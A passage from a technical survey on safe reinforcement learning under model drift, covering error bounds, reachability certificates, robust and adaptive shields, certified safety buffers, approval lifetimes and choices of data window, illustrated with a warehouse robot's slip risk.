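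|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| 0.003 | 29.7 | 22.9 | 45.8 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 | 99.5 |
| 0.03 | 297 | 74.8 | 149.6 |

The two bounds nearly agree for very small errors. The overlap bound improves on the lemma when η is comparable to 1 − γ or larger, so the improvement is greatest for systems that plan far ahead. But the doubled version still exceeds 100 at η = 0.03. It is informative about an optimised policy only when the error is below about 0.01, compared with 0.005 for the original lemma.

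Lobel and Parr prove that no smaller bound for a fixed policy holds for every MDP. In their example, one version of a system earns a reward of 1 at every step forever. The other has a probability η at each step of falling into a state without rewards. With η = 0.03, the first version has a value of 100 and the second 25.2, so an unmodelled risk of 3 per cent per step has the same effect as cutting the average time in operation from 100 steps to 25.

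The error in a particular system can be much smaller than this worst case. Suppose the robot crosses the junction at every step and earns 1 per step until its first slip. The transition model gives a value of 33.6, but the actual value on the worn floor is 16.8. The error, also 16.8, is less than a quarter of the bound because the model already included some risk of slipping.

### Errors where the system actually goes

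All these bounds use the largest error anywhere in the model, but an error at a ramp the robot never uses does not change the risk of any mission. The proof by Rabiei and colleagues contains a tighter bound, which uses the average error before they replace it with the largest. At each step, the trajectories diverge by at most the average error over the states and actions the robot reaches, so the extra risk is at most the expected total error along the mission.

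If the robot is sent over the worn junction on only one mission in five, it averages one crossing per mission. The bound then falls from 0.15 to 0.03, and the true rise in risk, averaged over all missions, is 0.026.

Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, give a similar result for the loss from optimising a policy inside a world model. The loss is at most

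[2γ/(1 − γ)²] × (e_model + e_best),

where e_model is the average total variation error under the policy that looks best in the model, and e_best is the average error under the policy that is truly best. If the junction accounts for one step in twenty under both policies, each average is 0.0015 and the bound is 59. With an error of 0.03 at every step, the same formula would give 1,188. (Its constant is twice as large as in the doubled simulation lemma.)

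Current records contain evidence about e_model because the system is following the corresponding policy. They may contain none about e_best, since the best policy might use the resurfaced ramp that the robot avoids because of the stale model. Recent data can therefore support a claim about the present policy's risk more easily than a claim that no better policy exists.

The model's average error on the training data is a poor substitute for either figure because it can hide a serious error at one junction. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, recommend weighting errors by how often they occur under the relevant policies and how much they affect value.

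The second weight matters because total variation treats all errors alike. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that ignores the static predicts the picture badly but evaluates every policy correctly. Similarly, if worn wheels make the robot stop slightly to the left of its usual spot, the total variation error may be large while the slip risk stays the same. Hη would then greatly overstate the danger.

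### Why planning favours understated risks

The planner uses the model to choose actions, so the model's errors affect which states the system visits. Dann and colleagues describe this effect in learned simulators, where the optimiser finds small inaccuracies that produce an artificially high score and the policy then fails in the real environment.

Recurring drift can make a planner underestimate risk even when its model is right on average. For example, ten junctions might each be dry or wet with equal probability on any day, with a slip probability of 0.01 when dry and 0.05 when wet. The model holds yesterday's exact values, but each junction's condition today is independent of yesterday's. The average slip probability across all ten junctions is expected to be 0.03 on both days. But the planner chooses a junction that was dry yesterday, so it predicts a slip probability of 0.01 when today's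 expected value is 0.03. For five crossings of that junction today, the predicted risk of at least one slip is 0.049, and the expected true risk is 0.138.

Choosing the lowest estimate creates a bias, because a low estimate is more likely than a high one to be too low. Sampling error has the same effect. Wear that affects every junction equally makes the model too optimistic everywhere, but choosing the lowest estimate then adds no further bias. But if traffic causes the wear, it mainly affects the junctions that the planner prefers.

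A stale model can also make the planner keep a route that is no longer the best. Suppose a second junction has had a slip probability of 0.025 throughout. The model predicts a mission risk of 0.096 by the first junction and 0.119 by the second, so the planner uses the first. After the first junction wears, the true risks are 0.226 and 0.119. Keeping the old route adds 0.107 to the risk of each mission. This equals the error in the chosen route's predicted risk (0.130) minus its predicted advantage (0.023).

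Unlike the overstated risk at the resurfaced ramp, understated risks attract traffic, which at least gives a detector the crossings it needs.

Dann and colleagues propose searching for the policy whose value in the simulator differs most from its real value. They show that this search is itself a reinforcement-learning problem whose reward is a measure of the model's one-step error. In their continuous control experiments, the method reduced prediction error in strategically important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. But the search needs current data to measure the error, because on the old log the model's predictions for the worn junction would look as accurate as ever.

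### Rare transitions and reachability certificates

Engineers may need to prove that a system will finish its task, for example that a robot will eventually reach its charging station with probability 1. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) studies when such a proof still holds after the transition probabilities change.

The proof is a *certificate* that gives each state a non-negative number. At every state outside the target, taking one step must lower this number by at least some fixed amount on average. Since the number cannot fall below zero, the robot cannot avoid the target forever. A natural choice is the expected number of steps to the target, which falls by exactly 1 per step on average.

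Let B be the largest expected number of steps from any state in the estimated model. Let E be the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated probabilities over all transitions. The errors can raise the expected number after a step by at most BE, so the true fall is at least

1 − BE.

If this is positive, the certificate remains valid. Akshay and colleagues tested the condition on seven small MDPs by computing a certificate on one version and then changing the probabilities.

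| Benchmark | Total error E | Longest expected time B | Guaranteed fall | Smallest actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle, every forward probability 0.01 | 0.0167 | 200 | −2.33 | 0.500 |
| Cycle, one forward probability 0.01 | 0.020 | 82.5 | −0.65 | 0.783 |
| Cycle, every forward probability 0.1 | 0.020 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.933 |
| Network without loops | 0.010 | 3.1 | 0.97 | 0.999 |
| Grid | 0.010 | 5.0 | 0.95 | 0.998 |
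| Chain of six states | 0.010 | 15.7 | 0.84 | 0.997 |
| Sparse network of 100 states | 0.010 | 10,667 | −105.7 | 0.958 |

The condition fails in the three benchmarks where a rare transition makes the expected time long, but the certificate stayed valid in all seven benchmarks. The smallest actual fall was 0.5.

The proof's bound on the change in the expected number is twice as large as necessary. Any probability that one outcome gains is lost by others, so the expected number can change by at most BE/2. With this correction, the guaranteed fall for the cycle with one rare transition becomes 0.175 and the condition holds, but the other two failures would remain. The proof also adds up errors over the whole model, although the fall at each state depends only on the errors at that state.

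The test changes were also milder than the worst case. In every benchmark, the altered probabilities made the fall larger than 1 in at least one state, so part of the change helped the system reach its target. The tested changes did no serious harm, but the results do not rule out a more damaging change of the same size.

Suppose a robot is waiting at a faulty door that lets it through with probability 0.01 per attempt, so it needs 100 attempts on average. If the fault worsens and the door never opens, the probability has changed by only 0.01, but the robot will never get through. The corrected condition, BE/2 < 1, fails at exactly this point. A worst-case bound can therefore greatly overestimate the loss of safety from a random disturbance, yet be exact for a fault that removes the one transition the robot depends on. Mechanical failures are often closer to that kind of fault than to a random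 disturbance.

A valid certificate also provides little information about speed. If the expected fall drops from 1 to 0.5, the robot still arrives with probability 1, but the certificate guarantees only that the average journey takes at most twice as long.

Akshay and colleagues give a condition that engineers can check without calculating B, provided they know a lower bound p_min on every non-zero transition probability. It requires

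E < (p_min/2)^D / D,

where D is the number of steps on the shortest possible path to the target from the farthest state. With p_min = 0.1 and D = 5, the permitted total error is about 6 in 100 million, which no realistic log could establish.

The researchers prove that when p_min is unknown, no sample size based only on the size of the MDP and the required confidence is always enough to learn or check a certificate, because a vital transition may be too rare to appear in the samples. Even a p_min that was correct before drift may be wrong afterward.

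### Shields that allow for a range of models

A shield can protect against some model error if it plans for every operator in a set instead of a single estimate. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds this set from confidence intervals around the transition probabilities, and its shield assumes the most dangerous operator in the set.

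The shield also keeps a running risk budget. At each step, it permits a choice only if the expected budget afterwards, under worst-case transition probabilities, does not exceed the current one. This prevents a series of individually acceptable steps from together exceeding the risk limit for the whole mission, as they can with common probabilistic shields.

At the junction, the log of 1,000 crossings gives an interval from 0.012 to 0.031 for the probability of a slip. The worst-case risk for five crossings is 1 − 0.969⁵ = 0.146, just within the initial budget of 0.15, so the shield permits the mission. A slip would use up a budget of 1, so the budget remaining after a safe first crossing can be at most 0.123, because 0.031 × 1 + 0.969 × 0.123 = 0.15.

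Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their robust shield permits meets the risk limit if the true operator lies in the set. They compared this shield with one based on point estimates in two versions each of three simulated environments. The point-estimate shield often failed to meet the safety requirement with small to moderate samples, even when it earned high rewards. The robust shield met the requirement in the reported tests but earned less with small samples. In one environment, the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that no shield could meet the limit. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, repeated for three training runs, so the measured safety rates are coarse. The environments also stayed constant, so the tests cover sampling error but not drift.

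The price of the extra caution is lost reward, and the smallest transition probability strongly affects the bound on this loss. For undiscounted rewards, the bound includes the term

ηH_max / (κ + ηH_max),

which is a share of the largest possible difference in total reward. Here η is the largest total variation distance between the true operator and any operator in the set. H_max limits the expected time until the outcome for safety is settled, and κ is the amount by which the safest policy's worst-case risk lies below the limit. With η = 0.001, κ = 0.05 and an outcome settled within five steps, the term is 9 per cent.

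If engineers do not know H_max, they can use the paper's conservative value of n/q^n, where n is the number of states the shield tracks and q depends on the smallest transition probabilities. For ten states and q = 0.1, this is 100 billion steps, and the term is practically 100 per cent. Halving q multiplies H_max by 1,024. The value is this large mainly because it allows for a long chain of rare transitions, and the true time may be far shorter. For discounted rewards, the paper gives an alternative with a term Tη for a chosen horizon T, which does not depend on rare transitions but adds a term for ending the calculation early.

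None of these terms limits the risk once drift moves the true operator outside the set, but the Hη bound can. The worn floor's slip probability of 0.05 is 0.019 above the top of the interval, so a policy that meets the limit of 0.15 at the top of the interval has a true risk of at most 0.15 + 5 × 0.019 = 0.245. The actual risk is 0.226, so the shield still permits missions that exceed the warehouse's limit by about half.

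## How can a safety margin allow for change that has not been detected?

A confidence interval around an old estimate covers sampling error but not later drift, so it eventually stops being a sufficient margin. If engineers can say how fast conditions might change, they can calculate when this will happen. They can also require fresh evidence before the system operates close to its limits, or make it more cautious when change seems likely. Each of these methods depends on an assumption about how fast conditions drift.

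### An expiry time for the model

The Hη bound limits the extra risk over H steps when the error per step is at most η. A safety margin m can therefore absorb an error of m/H per step. Sampling error e uses up part of this. If the true probabilities move by at most v per step, the remainder lasts for

(m/H − e) / v

steps, which is the model's expiry time.

At the warehouse junction, the margin of 0.054 is spread over five crossings, so it can absorb an error of 0.0108 in the slip probability. Sampling error, at 95 per cent one-sided confidence, accounts for 1.645 × 0.0044, or 0.0073, which leaves 0.0035 for undetected change. If wear raises the slip probability by at most one millionth per crossing, the model expires after about 3,500 crossings, or 700 missions.

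If the wear could be ten times as fast, the expiry time would be 350 crossings. At that rate, as in the earlier example of slow wear, the model becomes stale after about 1,200 crossings, usually before the CUSUM test raises an alarm. Engineers who had assumed that rate would have replaced the model before it became stale. An expired model may still be accurate, but the log no longer supports the claim that the risk is within its limit.

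The figure of 3,500 is approximate. Calculating the mission risk exactly instead of using the linear bound would add about 1,200 crossings, but the normal approximation understates the upper limit for rare events. For 20 slips in 1,000 crossings, the exact one-sided upper limit is about 0.029, and with both corrections the expiry time is about 3,000 crossings. The expiry period also starts before deployment, because the records in the log of 1,000 crossings are already 500 crossings old on average when the log ends, and the slip rate may have drifted in that time.

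### The smallest change that exhausts the margin

A sudden jump can use up the whole margin, and only a detector or an inspection can reveal it. At the junction, a jump to 0.032 just uses up the margin, and it takes about 3,000 crossings to detect with an ARL of 10,000 crossings. A jump to 0.035 raises the risk per mission to 0.163, above the limit of 0.15, and takes about 390 missions to detect. Someone who knows the alarm threshold may be able to keep a deliberate change below it.

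A wider margin narrows this gap. Suppose the planner allows fewer crossings per mission, with the same log, risk limit and assumed drift speed:

| Crossings per mission | Predicted risk | Slip probability that exhausts the margin | Crossings to detect it | Missions to detect it | Expiry time in crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.096 | 0.032 | 2,970 | 590 | 3,500 |
| 4 | 0.078 | 0.040 | 1,180 | 300 | 10,800 |
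| 3 | 0.059 | 0.053 | 490 | 160 | 23,100 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.078 | 180 | 90 | 47,900 |

Reducing the number of crossings from five to three raises the expiry time more than sixfold. Only a larger jump can then exhaust the margin, and larger jumps take far fewer crossings to detect. However, missions must be shorter or routes longer.

### Buffers that recent data must justify

Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, describe a controller that starts with a large buffer and reduces it only when recent data show that a smaller one is enough. This reverses the usual approach, in which a system carries on until a detector finds evidence of a problem. The buffer is a physical allowance, such as a distance in metres, rather than a gap between two probabilities.

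The controller uses a *control barrier function* h, a number that is at least zero as long as the state is safe. For a robot, h could be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the distance needed to brake. The controller permits an action only if

h(predicted next state) − c ≥ (1 − γ) × h(present state),

where c is the buffer and γ is the largest share of h that the robot may use up in one step. After each step, the controller measures how far the actual h fell short of the prediction. If the shortfall never exceeds c, the robot stays safe.

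Engineers choose a list of candidate buffers, all smaller than a fallback that they know to be sufficient. For each candidate, the controller tests the hypothesis that the probability of exceeding it is at least α at every step. The evidence against this hypothesis starts at 1, and after each step the controller multiplies it by

1 + λ(α − Z),

where Z is 1 if the shortfall exceeded the candidate and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bet. If the hypothesis is true, the average multiplier is at most one. By the same betting argument as for e-detectors, the probability that the evidence ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. When the evidence does reach 1/δ, the controller certifies the candidate.

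In an example from the paper, α is 0.1, λ is 0.5 and δ is 0.05. Each step without an exceedance multiplies the evidence by 1.05, and each exceedance multiplies it by 0.55. The evidence passes the threshold of 20 after 62 steps in a row without an exceedance, since 1.05⁶² is 20.6. Making up for a single exceedance takes about 12 more steps without one.

Testing many candidates does not require a higher threshold. A shortfall that exceeds a large buffer also exceeds every smaller one, so the evidence for a larger candidate is always at least as strong as the evidence for a smaller one. Trakas and colleagues use this ordering to prove that the probability of any false certification is at most δ, however many candidates there are.

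### The reserve for later increases in risk

A certificate supports the claim that the risk of exceeding the buffer was below α at some moment during the test, but that risk may have risen since. Trakas and colleagues demonstrate this with simulated daily share prices. With α at 0.05, the test certified on day 725 that a buffer of a 2.3 per cent daily loss was sufficient. The probability of a larger loss was below 5 per cent that day, but it later rose above 5 per cent again.

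The controller therefore has a second, higher limit α₀, and the difference α₀ − α is a reserve. It uses a certified buffer only while an upper bound on the increase in risk since the test fits within the reserve. The bound allows for differences between the robot's present state and action and those in the test, as well as for drift in the disturbances that push the robot off course. If the distribution of disturbances moves by at most v per step in total variation distance, drift alone uses up the reserve after

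(α₀ − α) / v

steps, counted from the start of the test. This has the same form as the model's expiry time. The controller starts new tests at regular intervals to replace certificates that run out, and it divides δ among them so that the overall error probability stays the same.

The same method could monitor the junction, counting each slip as an exceedance. Suppose the warehouse wants to certify that the slip probability is below 0.028, leaving a reserve of 0.004 below the tolerable 0.032. If the true value is 0.02 and δ is 0.05, the paper's bound on the average certification time is about 2,300 crossings with the best choice of λ. At a drift of one millionth per crossing, the certificate expires 4,000 crossings after the test begins, so the robot can use it for about 1,700 crossings. Until it has its first certificate, the robot would need a fallback, such as missions of only three crossings.

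### Results in a simulated maze

Trakas and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot in a corridor and in a maze. In the maze, each step displaces the robot by up to a centimetre in a random direction, and the typical displacement slowly grows and shrinks. The controller is given the largest possible displacement and how fast the distribution can drift, but not the distribution itself. The table gives averages over 200 runs, with α₀ = 0.30, α = 0.25 and δ = 0.20 for the certified buffers.

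| Controller | Average buffer, as a share of the fallback | Mission time (seconds) | Steps that broke the barrier condition | Runs in which the risk ever exceeded α₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback buffer throughout | 1.00 | 54.4 | 0.0% | 0% |
| Certified buffers, simplest bound on later risk | 0.97 | 54.4 | 0.1% | 0% |
| Certified buffers, tightest bound on later risk | 0.52 | 51.3 | 7.4% | 0% |
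| Quantile tracking | 0.50 | 51.2 | 8.0% | 65.5% |

*Quantile tracking* raises the buffer after an exceedance and lowers it slightly otherwise, so that exceedances occur at a target rate in the long run. It is about as fast as the best certified version but controls only the average risk, so the risk at individual steps can be much higher. The certified version kept the risk within α₀ at every step of all 200 runs. It was three seconds faster per mission than the fallback, but only when its bound on later risk used detailed knowledge of the obstacles' shapes.

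Doubling the reserve from 0.05 to 0.10, by lowering α to 0.20, had opposite effects on the two certified versions. With the simplest bound, certificates lasted longer, so the average buffer fell from 0.97 to 0.82 of the fallback. With the tightest bound, the stricter α made certificates harder to obtain, so the average buffer rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

The guarantee holds only if future change stays within an assumed limit. In the main simulations, the researchers limited the drift to 0.0005 per step and gave the controller this figure. With the smaller reserve and the simplest bound, a certificate could last at most 100 steps, or 20 seconds, from the start of its test. When the drift was ten times as fast, a version with the larger reserve used the fallback almost all the time.

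The researchers also tried reducing the allowance for later increases in risk. With no allowance, the risk exceeded α₀ at some point in 5.5 per cent of maze runs at the slower drift speed and 12 per cent at the faster one. In the corridor, the figures were 16 and 20 per cent. A quarter of the full allowance cut these figures to 1.5 per cent or less, so the full allowance was very cautious in these simulations. A warehouse could not run this check on a real floor, because it requires the true risk at every step. The guarantee also fails if drift ever makes the fallback buffer too small.

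A limit of 0.30 per step is weak protection in itself. With these settings, the paper's upper bound on the probability of leaving the safe region at any time during a run reaches 1 by the twelfth step, 2.4 seconds into a 51-second mission. However, a run can break the barrier condition without a collision, and no run with the full allowance touched an obstacle.

A stricter limit would require much more evidence. Suppose α₀ is 0.001, half of it is held in reserve, and δ is 0.05. The test then needs about 6,000 steps without an exceedance. The certificate will be usable when it arrives only if the drift is slower than about one part in 12 million per step.

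### Forecast change and the capacity to recover

*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) considers systems that keep learning after deployment. Such a system can often adapt to a change eventually, but it may act unsafely before then. The paper's method makes the shield stricter when a forecast change is larger than those the system has recovered from.

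One neural network summarises the most recent transitions as a list of numbers, the *context*. A second network forecasts the context ten updates ahead. The distance A between the present and forecast contexts measures the predicted change. To set the system's recovery capacity C, engineers collect the changes in its training runs after which the rate of safety violations, averaged over a recovery period, stayed within a tolerated level. C is a high quantile of the sizes of these changes.

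If A is greater than C, the highest predicted risk that the shield permits falls from its usual value τ₀ to

τ₀ − k(A/C − 1),

where k sets how strongly the shield reacts. For example, with τ₀ = 0.10 and k = 0.1, a forecast change of one and a half times the capacity halves the permitted risk to 0.05. A further version of the method also penalises risky actions during learning.

The test was a simulation of a car merging onto a motorway. Traffic switched at random between regimes that differed in density, speed, driver aggressiveness and the amount of noise in the car's observations. The table gives the share of time steps with a safety violation, such as a collision or too small a gap, averaged over ten repetitions.

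| Method | First 1,000 steps after a switch | Worst 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 6.9% | 8.4% |
| Penalty only | 5.6% | 4.2% |
| Shield only | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| Shield and penalty | 4.4% | 5.4% |

These figures do not measure how well the car recovers from a single change. The traffic switched with a probability of one half at every step, so each window of 1,000 steps contains about 500 further switches, and even the calmest setting that Tomashevskiy tried had about ten. Such frequent, random switching also leaves little to forecast, because the current regime gives almost no information about the regime ten steps later.

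The experiment does not include a shield with a fixed threshold either, so the reduction in violations may come from shielding in general and not from comparing forecast change with capacity. A car that merely hesitated would also have fewer violations, and Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the paper does not fully analyze task performance.

The definition of capacity has a weakness too, because it counts only the changes from which the system recovered. If the system recovered from only half of the changes of a certain size, that size could still fall within its capacity. A safer definition would use the share of changes of each size from which the system recovered.

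### Shields that adapt to new data

The adaptive shield of Brorholt and colleagues estimates an interval for each transition probability. By default, it recalculates these intervals and the permitted actions every 1,000 training episodes. As data accumulate, the intervals narrow and the shield can permit more actions. In one test, a system earned rewards for visiting points near a gravity well. The learned policy was unsafe in 99.2 per cent of episodes without a shield, about 4 per cent with the adaptive shield, and 4.5 per cent with a shield that used the true probabilities. With the adaptive shield, the system earned less than half as much reward as it did with the shield that used the true probabilities.

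More frequent updates do not always make the final policy safer. In the paper's aircraft test, that policy was unsafe in 12.9 per cent of episodes with an update every 250 episodes, and in 7.0 per cent with an update every 2,000. A likely reason is that a cautious shield favours the first route that looks safe, because less familiar routes have wider intervals, and can then prevent the system from finding a better one. The researchers observed this effect in the same test.

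The intervals narrow as the number of records grows, however old the records are. Engineers could account for drift by widening each interval by v times the average age of its records. At the junction, the 95 per cent interval ends at 0.031, just below the tolerable limit of 0.032. If v were one millionth, the shield would stop permitting five-crossing missions once the records were roughly 1,000 crossings old on average.

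With this repair, the shield would eventually block actions that the system rarely takes, and the estimates for those actions would stop updating, as they do for the resurfaced ramp. In Brorholt and colleagues' experiments, the system avoids a similar problem by choosing a random action 5 per cent of the time, whether or not the shield allows it. This carries the same danger as DARLING's random probing.

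### Freshness limits on approvals

Some systems check each action just before carrying it out, but conditions can change even in that short time. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, study systems in which a large language model approves or rejects each proposed action. If the approval takes two seconds and the system acts every quarter of a second, the approval is based on a state eight steps old.

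Their remedy gives each approval a lifetime:

lifetime = distance to the safety limit / average recent change per step.

In a simulated sensor network, for example, at most 10 per cent of data packets may be lost. If the loss is now 6 per cent and has recently moved by 1 percentage point per step, approval of an action lasts four steps. If the action would take effect later than that, the system uses a fallback action.

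This rule rests on the same argument as the model's expiry time, but it uses the recent average change per step in place of the unknown maximum. A sudden change can therefore invalidate an approval before its lifetime ends, which is why Shraga and colleagues call the lifetime a heuristic.

They tested the rule in five simulated systems, with a fixed checker in place of the language model. Without a freshness limit, between 3.4 and 24.7 per cent of correct approvals were no longer valid eight steps later. With the limit, the range was 0 to 1.8 per cent. These percentages cover only the actions that the rule lets through, so a rule that blocked nearly everything could also produce low percentages. In the sensor network, at least, the rule eliminated expired approvals without lowering the average reward.

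An approval can expire even when the transition operator is constant, because the state moves. The rule is also difficult to apply to a transition model, since nobody can observe a slip probability directly. Suppose engineers estimated it from successive blocks of 200 crossings. On the sound floor, consecutive estimates would differ by about 0.011 on average by chance alone, or 0.000056 per crossing. Dividing the 0.0108 that the margin can absorb by this rate would give a lifetime of less than 200 crossings, even though the slip probability had not changed. Recent volatility is a useful guide for quantities that sensors measure precisely, such as packet loss, but not for the probability of a rare event.

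### Forecasting a policy's performance

An earlier approach predicts the effect of drift instead of bounding its speed. In 2020 Yash Chandak and colleagues proposed estimating how well a policy would have performed in each past period, fitting a trend to these estimates and extending it into the future. The system can then choose the policy with the best forecast, even if another policy would have done better in the past.

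A forecast can project gradual wear forward, whereas a fixed margin has to be large enough to cover it. Suppose four successive logs of 1,000 crossings give slip probabilities of 0.020, 0.022, 0.024 and 0.026. Extending the trend gives 0.028 for the next period, which is still tolerable. But the standard error of this forecast is about 0.006, larger than that of the estimate from any single log, so the one-sided 95 per cent upper limit is about 0.038. The warehouse therefore could not rely on five-crossing missions staying within the risk limit. Such a forecast also gives no warning of a sudden jump, because no trend precedes it.

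### What each method assumes about drift

The methods differ most in what they require engineers to know about future change.

| Method | Assumption about drift | What happens if drift is faster or different |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry time | A known maximum speed | The model becomes stale before it expires |
| Certified buffers | A known maximum speed, and a fallback buffer that is always sufficient | The risk may exceed α₀ although a certificate still appears valid |
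| Forecast change and recovery capacity | Networks can forecast the change, and past recoveries are a guide to future ones | The shield does not become stricter in time |
| Adaptive shield | No drift | Intervals narrow around outdated probabilities |
| Freshness limit | The next few steps resemble the recent ones | Some approvals expire before the system acts on them |
| Performance forecast | Past trends continue | The forecast is wrong, with no warning from the data |

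Certified buffers have an advantage over a fixed expiry time: fresh data can renew them. If the shortfalls grow, new tests stop producing certificates, and the controller returns to its fallback as the old certificates expire. But how long each certificate lasts depends on the maximum drift speed, which the test does not measure.

Slip records give only weak support for such a maximum. Suppose the warehouse compares two logs of 1,000 crossings and finds the same slip rate in both. The standard error of the difference is about 0.0063, so a rise of up to 0.0103 is still compatible with the data at 95 per cent one-sided confidence. To rule out an average drift of more than one millionth per crossing, the midpoints of the two logs would have to be more than 10,000 crossings apart, about three times the expiry time at that drift speed. Even then, the comparison would cover only average drift in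 the past. The warehouse would need other evidence, such as friction measurements on older floors of the same material, to set a useful limit on future drift.

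## From which data should the model be re-estimated?

An alarm ends the detection delay, but the risk continues until the system has a better model. When the slip probability at the warehouse junction rises from 0.02 to 0.05, CUSUM detects the change after about 566 crossings. Estimating the new value to within 0.005, with 95 per cent confidence, takes

1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.005² ≈ 7,300

new crossings, or 1,460 missions. If the robot still made five crossings per mission, about 330 of those missions would include a slip, while the warehouse's limit permits 219.

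Engineers do not always need that much precision. Two-crossing missions stay within the limit if the slip probability is at most 0.078, and 15 slips in 300 crossings are enough to show this with 95 per cent confidence. Three-crossing missions require a slip probability below 0.053. The true value, 0.05, is so close to this threshold that confirming it is lower would take about 17,000 crossings. The warehouse could therefore switch to two-crossing missions at the alarm and refine the estimate during those missions.

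The crossings between the change and the alarm also count as new data, but engineers have to decide where they begin. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (Mahmood, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the last moment its CUSUM statistic was zero. At the junction, this choice overstates the slip probability when the alarm comes early, though it errs on the side of caution, at least. An alarm 300 crossings after the last reset requires at least 20 slips, a rate of 6.7 per cent, and an earlier alarm requires a higher rate.

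### The best window under steady drift

Gradual wear has no clear starting point, so engineers have to choose how far back to go. If the slip probability can move by at most Δ per crossing, the sampling error and the largest possible drift error of an estimate from the latest r crossings add up to about

σ/√r + rΔ,

where σ is the standard deviation of a single outcome (0.14 at a slip probability of 0.02). This sum is smallest when its derivative with respect to r is zero, which gives

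r = (σ/2Δ)^(2/3).

At this window the total error is 1.5σ/√r. The best window is therefore proportional to Δ^(−2/3) and the error to Δ^(1/3). Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, give the same powers and note that earlier work proved that this rate for the error is the best possible.

At a drift of one millionth per crossing, the best window at the junction is about 1,700 crossings and the error is 0.005. If the floor wears ten times as fast, the best window shrinks to about 370 crossings and the error grows to 0.011, about the most that five-crossing missions can tolerate (0.0108). But the drift term is a worst case. When wear is steady, the average record is only half a window old, so the best window at this faster rate is about 580 crossings and the error is 0.009, which still leaves almost no margin.

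### One row of the transition operator

A state-action pair with k possible next states has k probabilities to estimate. Mazzetto reports that the best window is proportional to (k/Δ²)^(1/3) and the total variation error is proportional to (kΔ)^(1/3). With eight times as many next states, both the window and the error double.

In this result, Δ is the drift between consecutive records of the same row. If the whole operator drifts steadily, a row that the system visits one thousandth as often as another drifts 1,000 times as far between visits. Its best window contains one hundredth as many records, covers ten times as long a period, and gives ten times the error. A single window for the whole table would therefore be too long for some rows and too short for others.

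Mazzetto assumes that the records are independent, but successive states of a Markov chain are not. Considering one row of the operator at a time largely solves this, because repeated visits to the same state-action pair give independent outcomes while the operator is constant. *Learning Finite-Memory Binary Sources* (2026) uses the same property for binary sequences. The outcomes remain independent under drift if every crossing wears the floor equally. If the drift depends on calendar time and a slip delays the next crossing, they are only approximately independent.

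### Adaptive windows

Engineers rarely know Δ. Adaptive methods work without it by comparing estimates from windows of different lengths. Mazzetto's algorithm starts with the latest record and repeatedly doubles the window, comparing each new estimate with those from the shorter windows. If two estimates differ by more than sampling error can explain, it stops and returns the estimate from the longest window it has accepted.

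Han and colleagues instead score every window length. To estimate a window's drift error, they compare its average with that of each shorter window, subtract an allowance for sampling error in both averages, and take the largest remaining gap. They then add the window's own sampling allowance and choose the window with the lowest total. They prove that, whatever the pattern of drift, the resulting error is within constant and logarithmic factors of the best window's. After a sudden change, the method does about as well as if engineers had known the change point.

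Those factors can be large for rare events. With an error probability of 0.05, Mazzetto's published constants would require more than a million crossings of the worn floor before the algorithm excluded the old records. Han and colleagues' allowance is much smaller because it accounts for how little the outcomes vary. But with a log of 100,000 crossings from the sound floor, their method would still typically keep the whole log until about 5,300 crossings after the wear. A CUSUM test tuned to the right change needs about a tenth as many crossings. Adaptive windows are useful when nobody can describe the drift in advance, but they do not replace a detector for a known danger.

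*Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar guarantee without requiring a choice of window. Its estimator uses a *wavelet transform*, which in its simplest form rewrites the record as differences between the averages of neighbouring blocks, at many block lengths. The estimator sets small differences to zero, shrinks the others, and reconstructs the latest value. More elaborate wavelets can represent a complex trend with a few numbers, whereas a plain average always lags behind it. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) extends the window method to quantiles. This would suit a controller that needs a physical buffer large enough to cover, say, 95 per cent of errors.

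### Restart, forget, reset or recall

Adding new records to the old ones corrects a model slowly. *Robust estimation of a Markov chain transition matrix from multiple sample paths* (2025) shows that the bias in a row estimated from pooled records is an average of the differences between the sources, weighted by how many visits each contributes. With 1,000 crossings from before the wear, the bias falls to 0.005 only after 5,000 crossings on the worn floor. With 10,000 old crossings, it takes 50,000 new ones.

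Discarding the old data and starting again removes this bias at once. MASTER and DARLING both restart their learning algorithms after an alarm. Restarting suits a sudden, severe change that affects most transitions, but after a false alarm it discards a log that was still valid. After a false alarm on a sound floor, the robot would need about 650 more crossings to show again, with 95 per cent confidence, that five-crossing missions are within the limit.

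Gradual forgetting gives each record a weight that declines with age. If the weight falls by 0.1 per cent per crossing, the estimate is about as precise as one from 2,000 equally weighted records. After the jump to 0.05, the bias falls to 0.005 within about 1,800 crossings. The method suits continuous wear and needs no alarm, so false alarms do no harm. But the standard error on a sound floor never falls below 0.003, however long the log.

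A third option is to reset only the transitions that have changed. This suits a local fault, such as oil on one junction, and a false alarm discards only one transition's records. It is riskier when one cause affects many transitions. If every junction wears but only the busiest has triggered an alarm, the model still gives the old, low slip probabilities for the others, and the planner will send the robot there. Neither Mahmood and colleagues' experiments nor the world-model experiments described below test this option.

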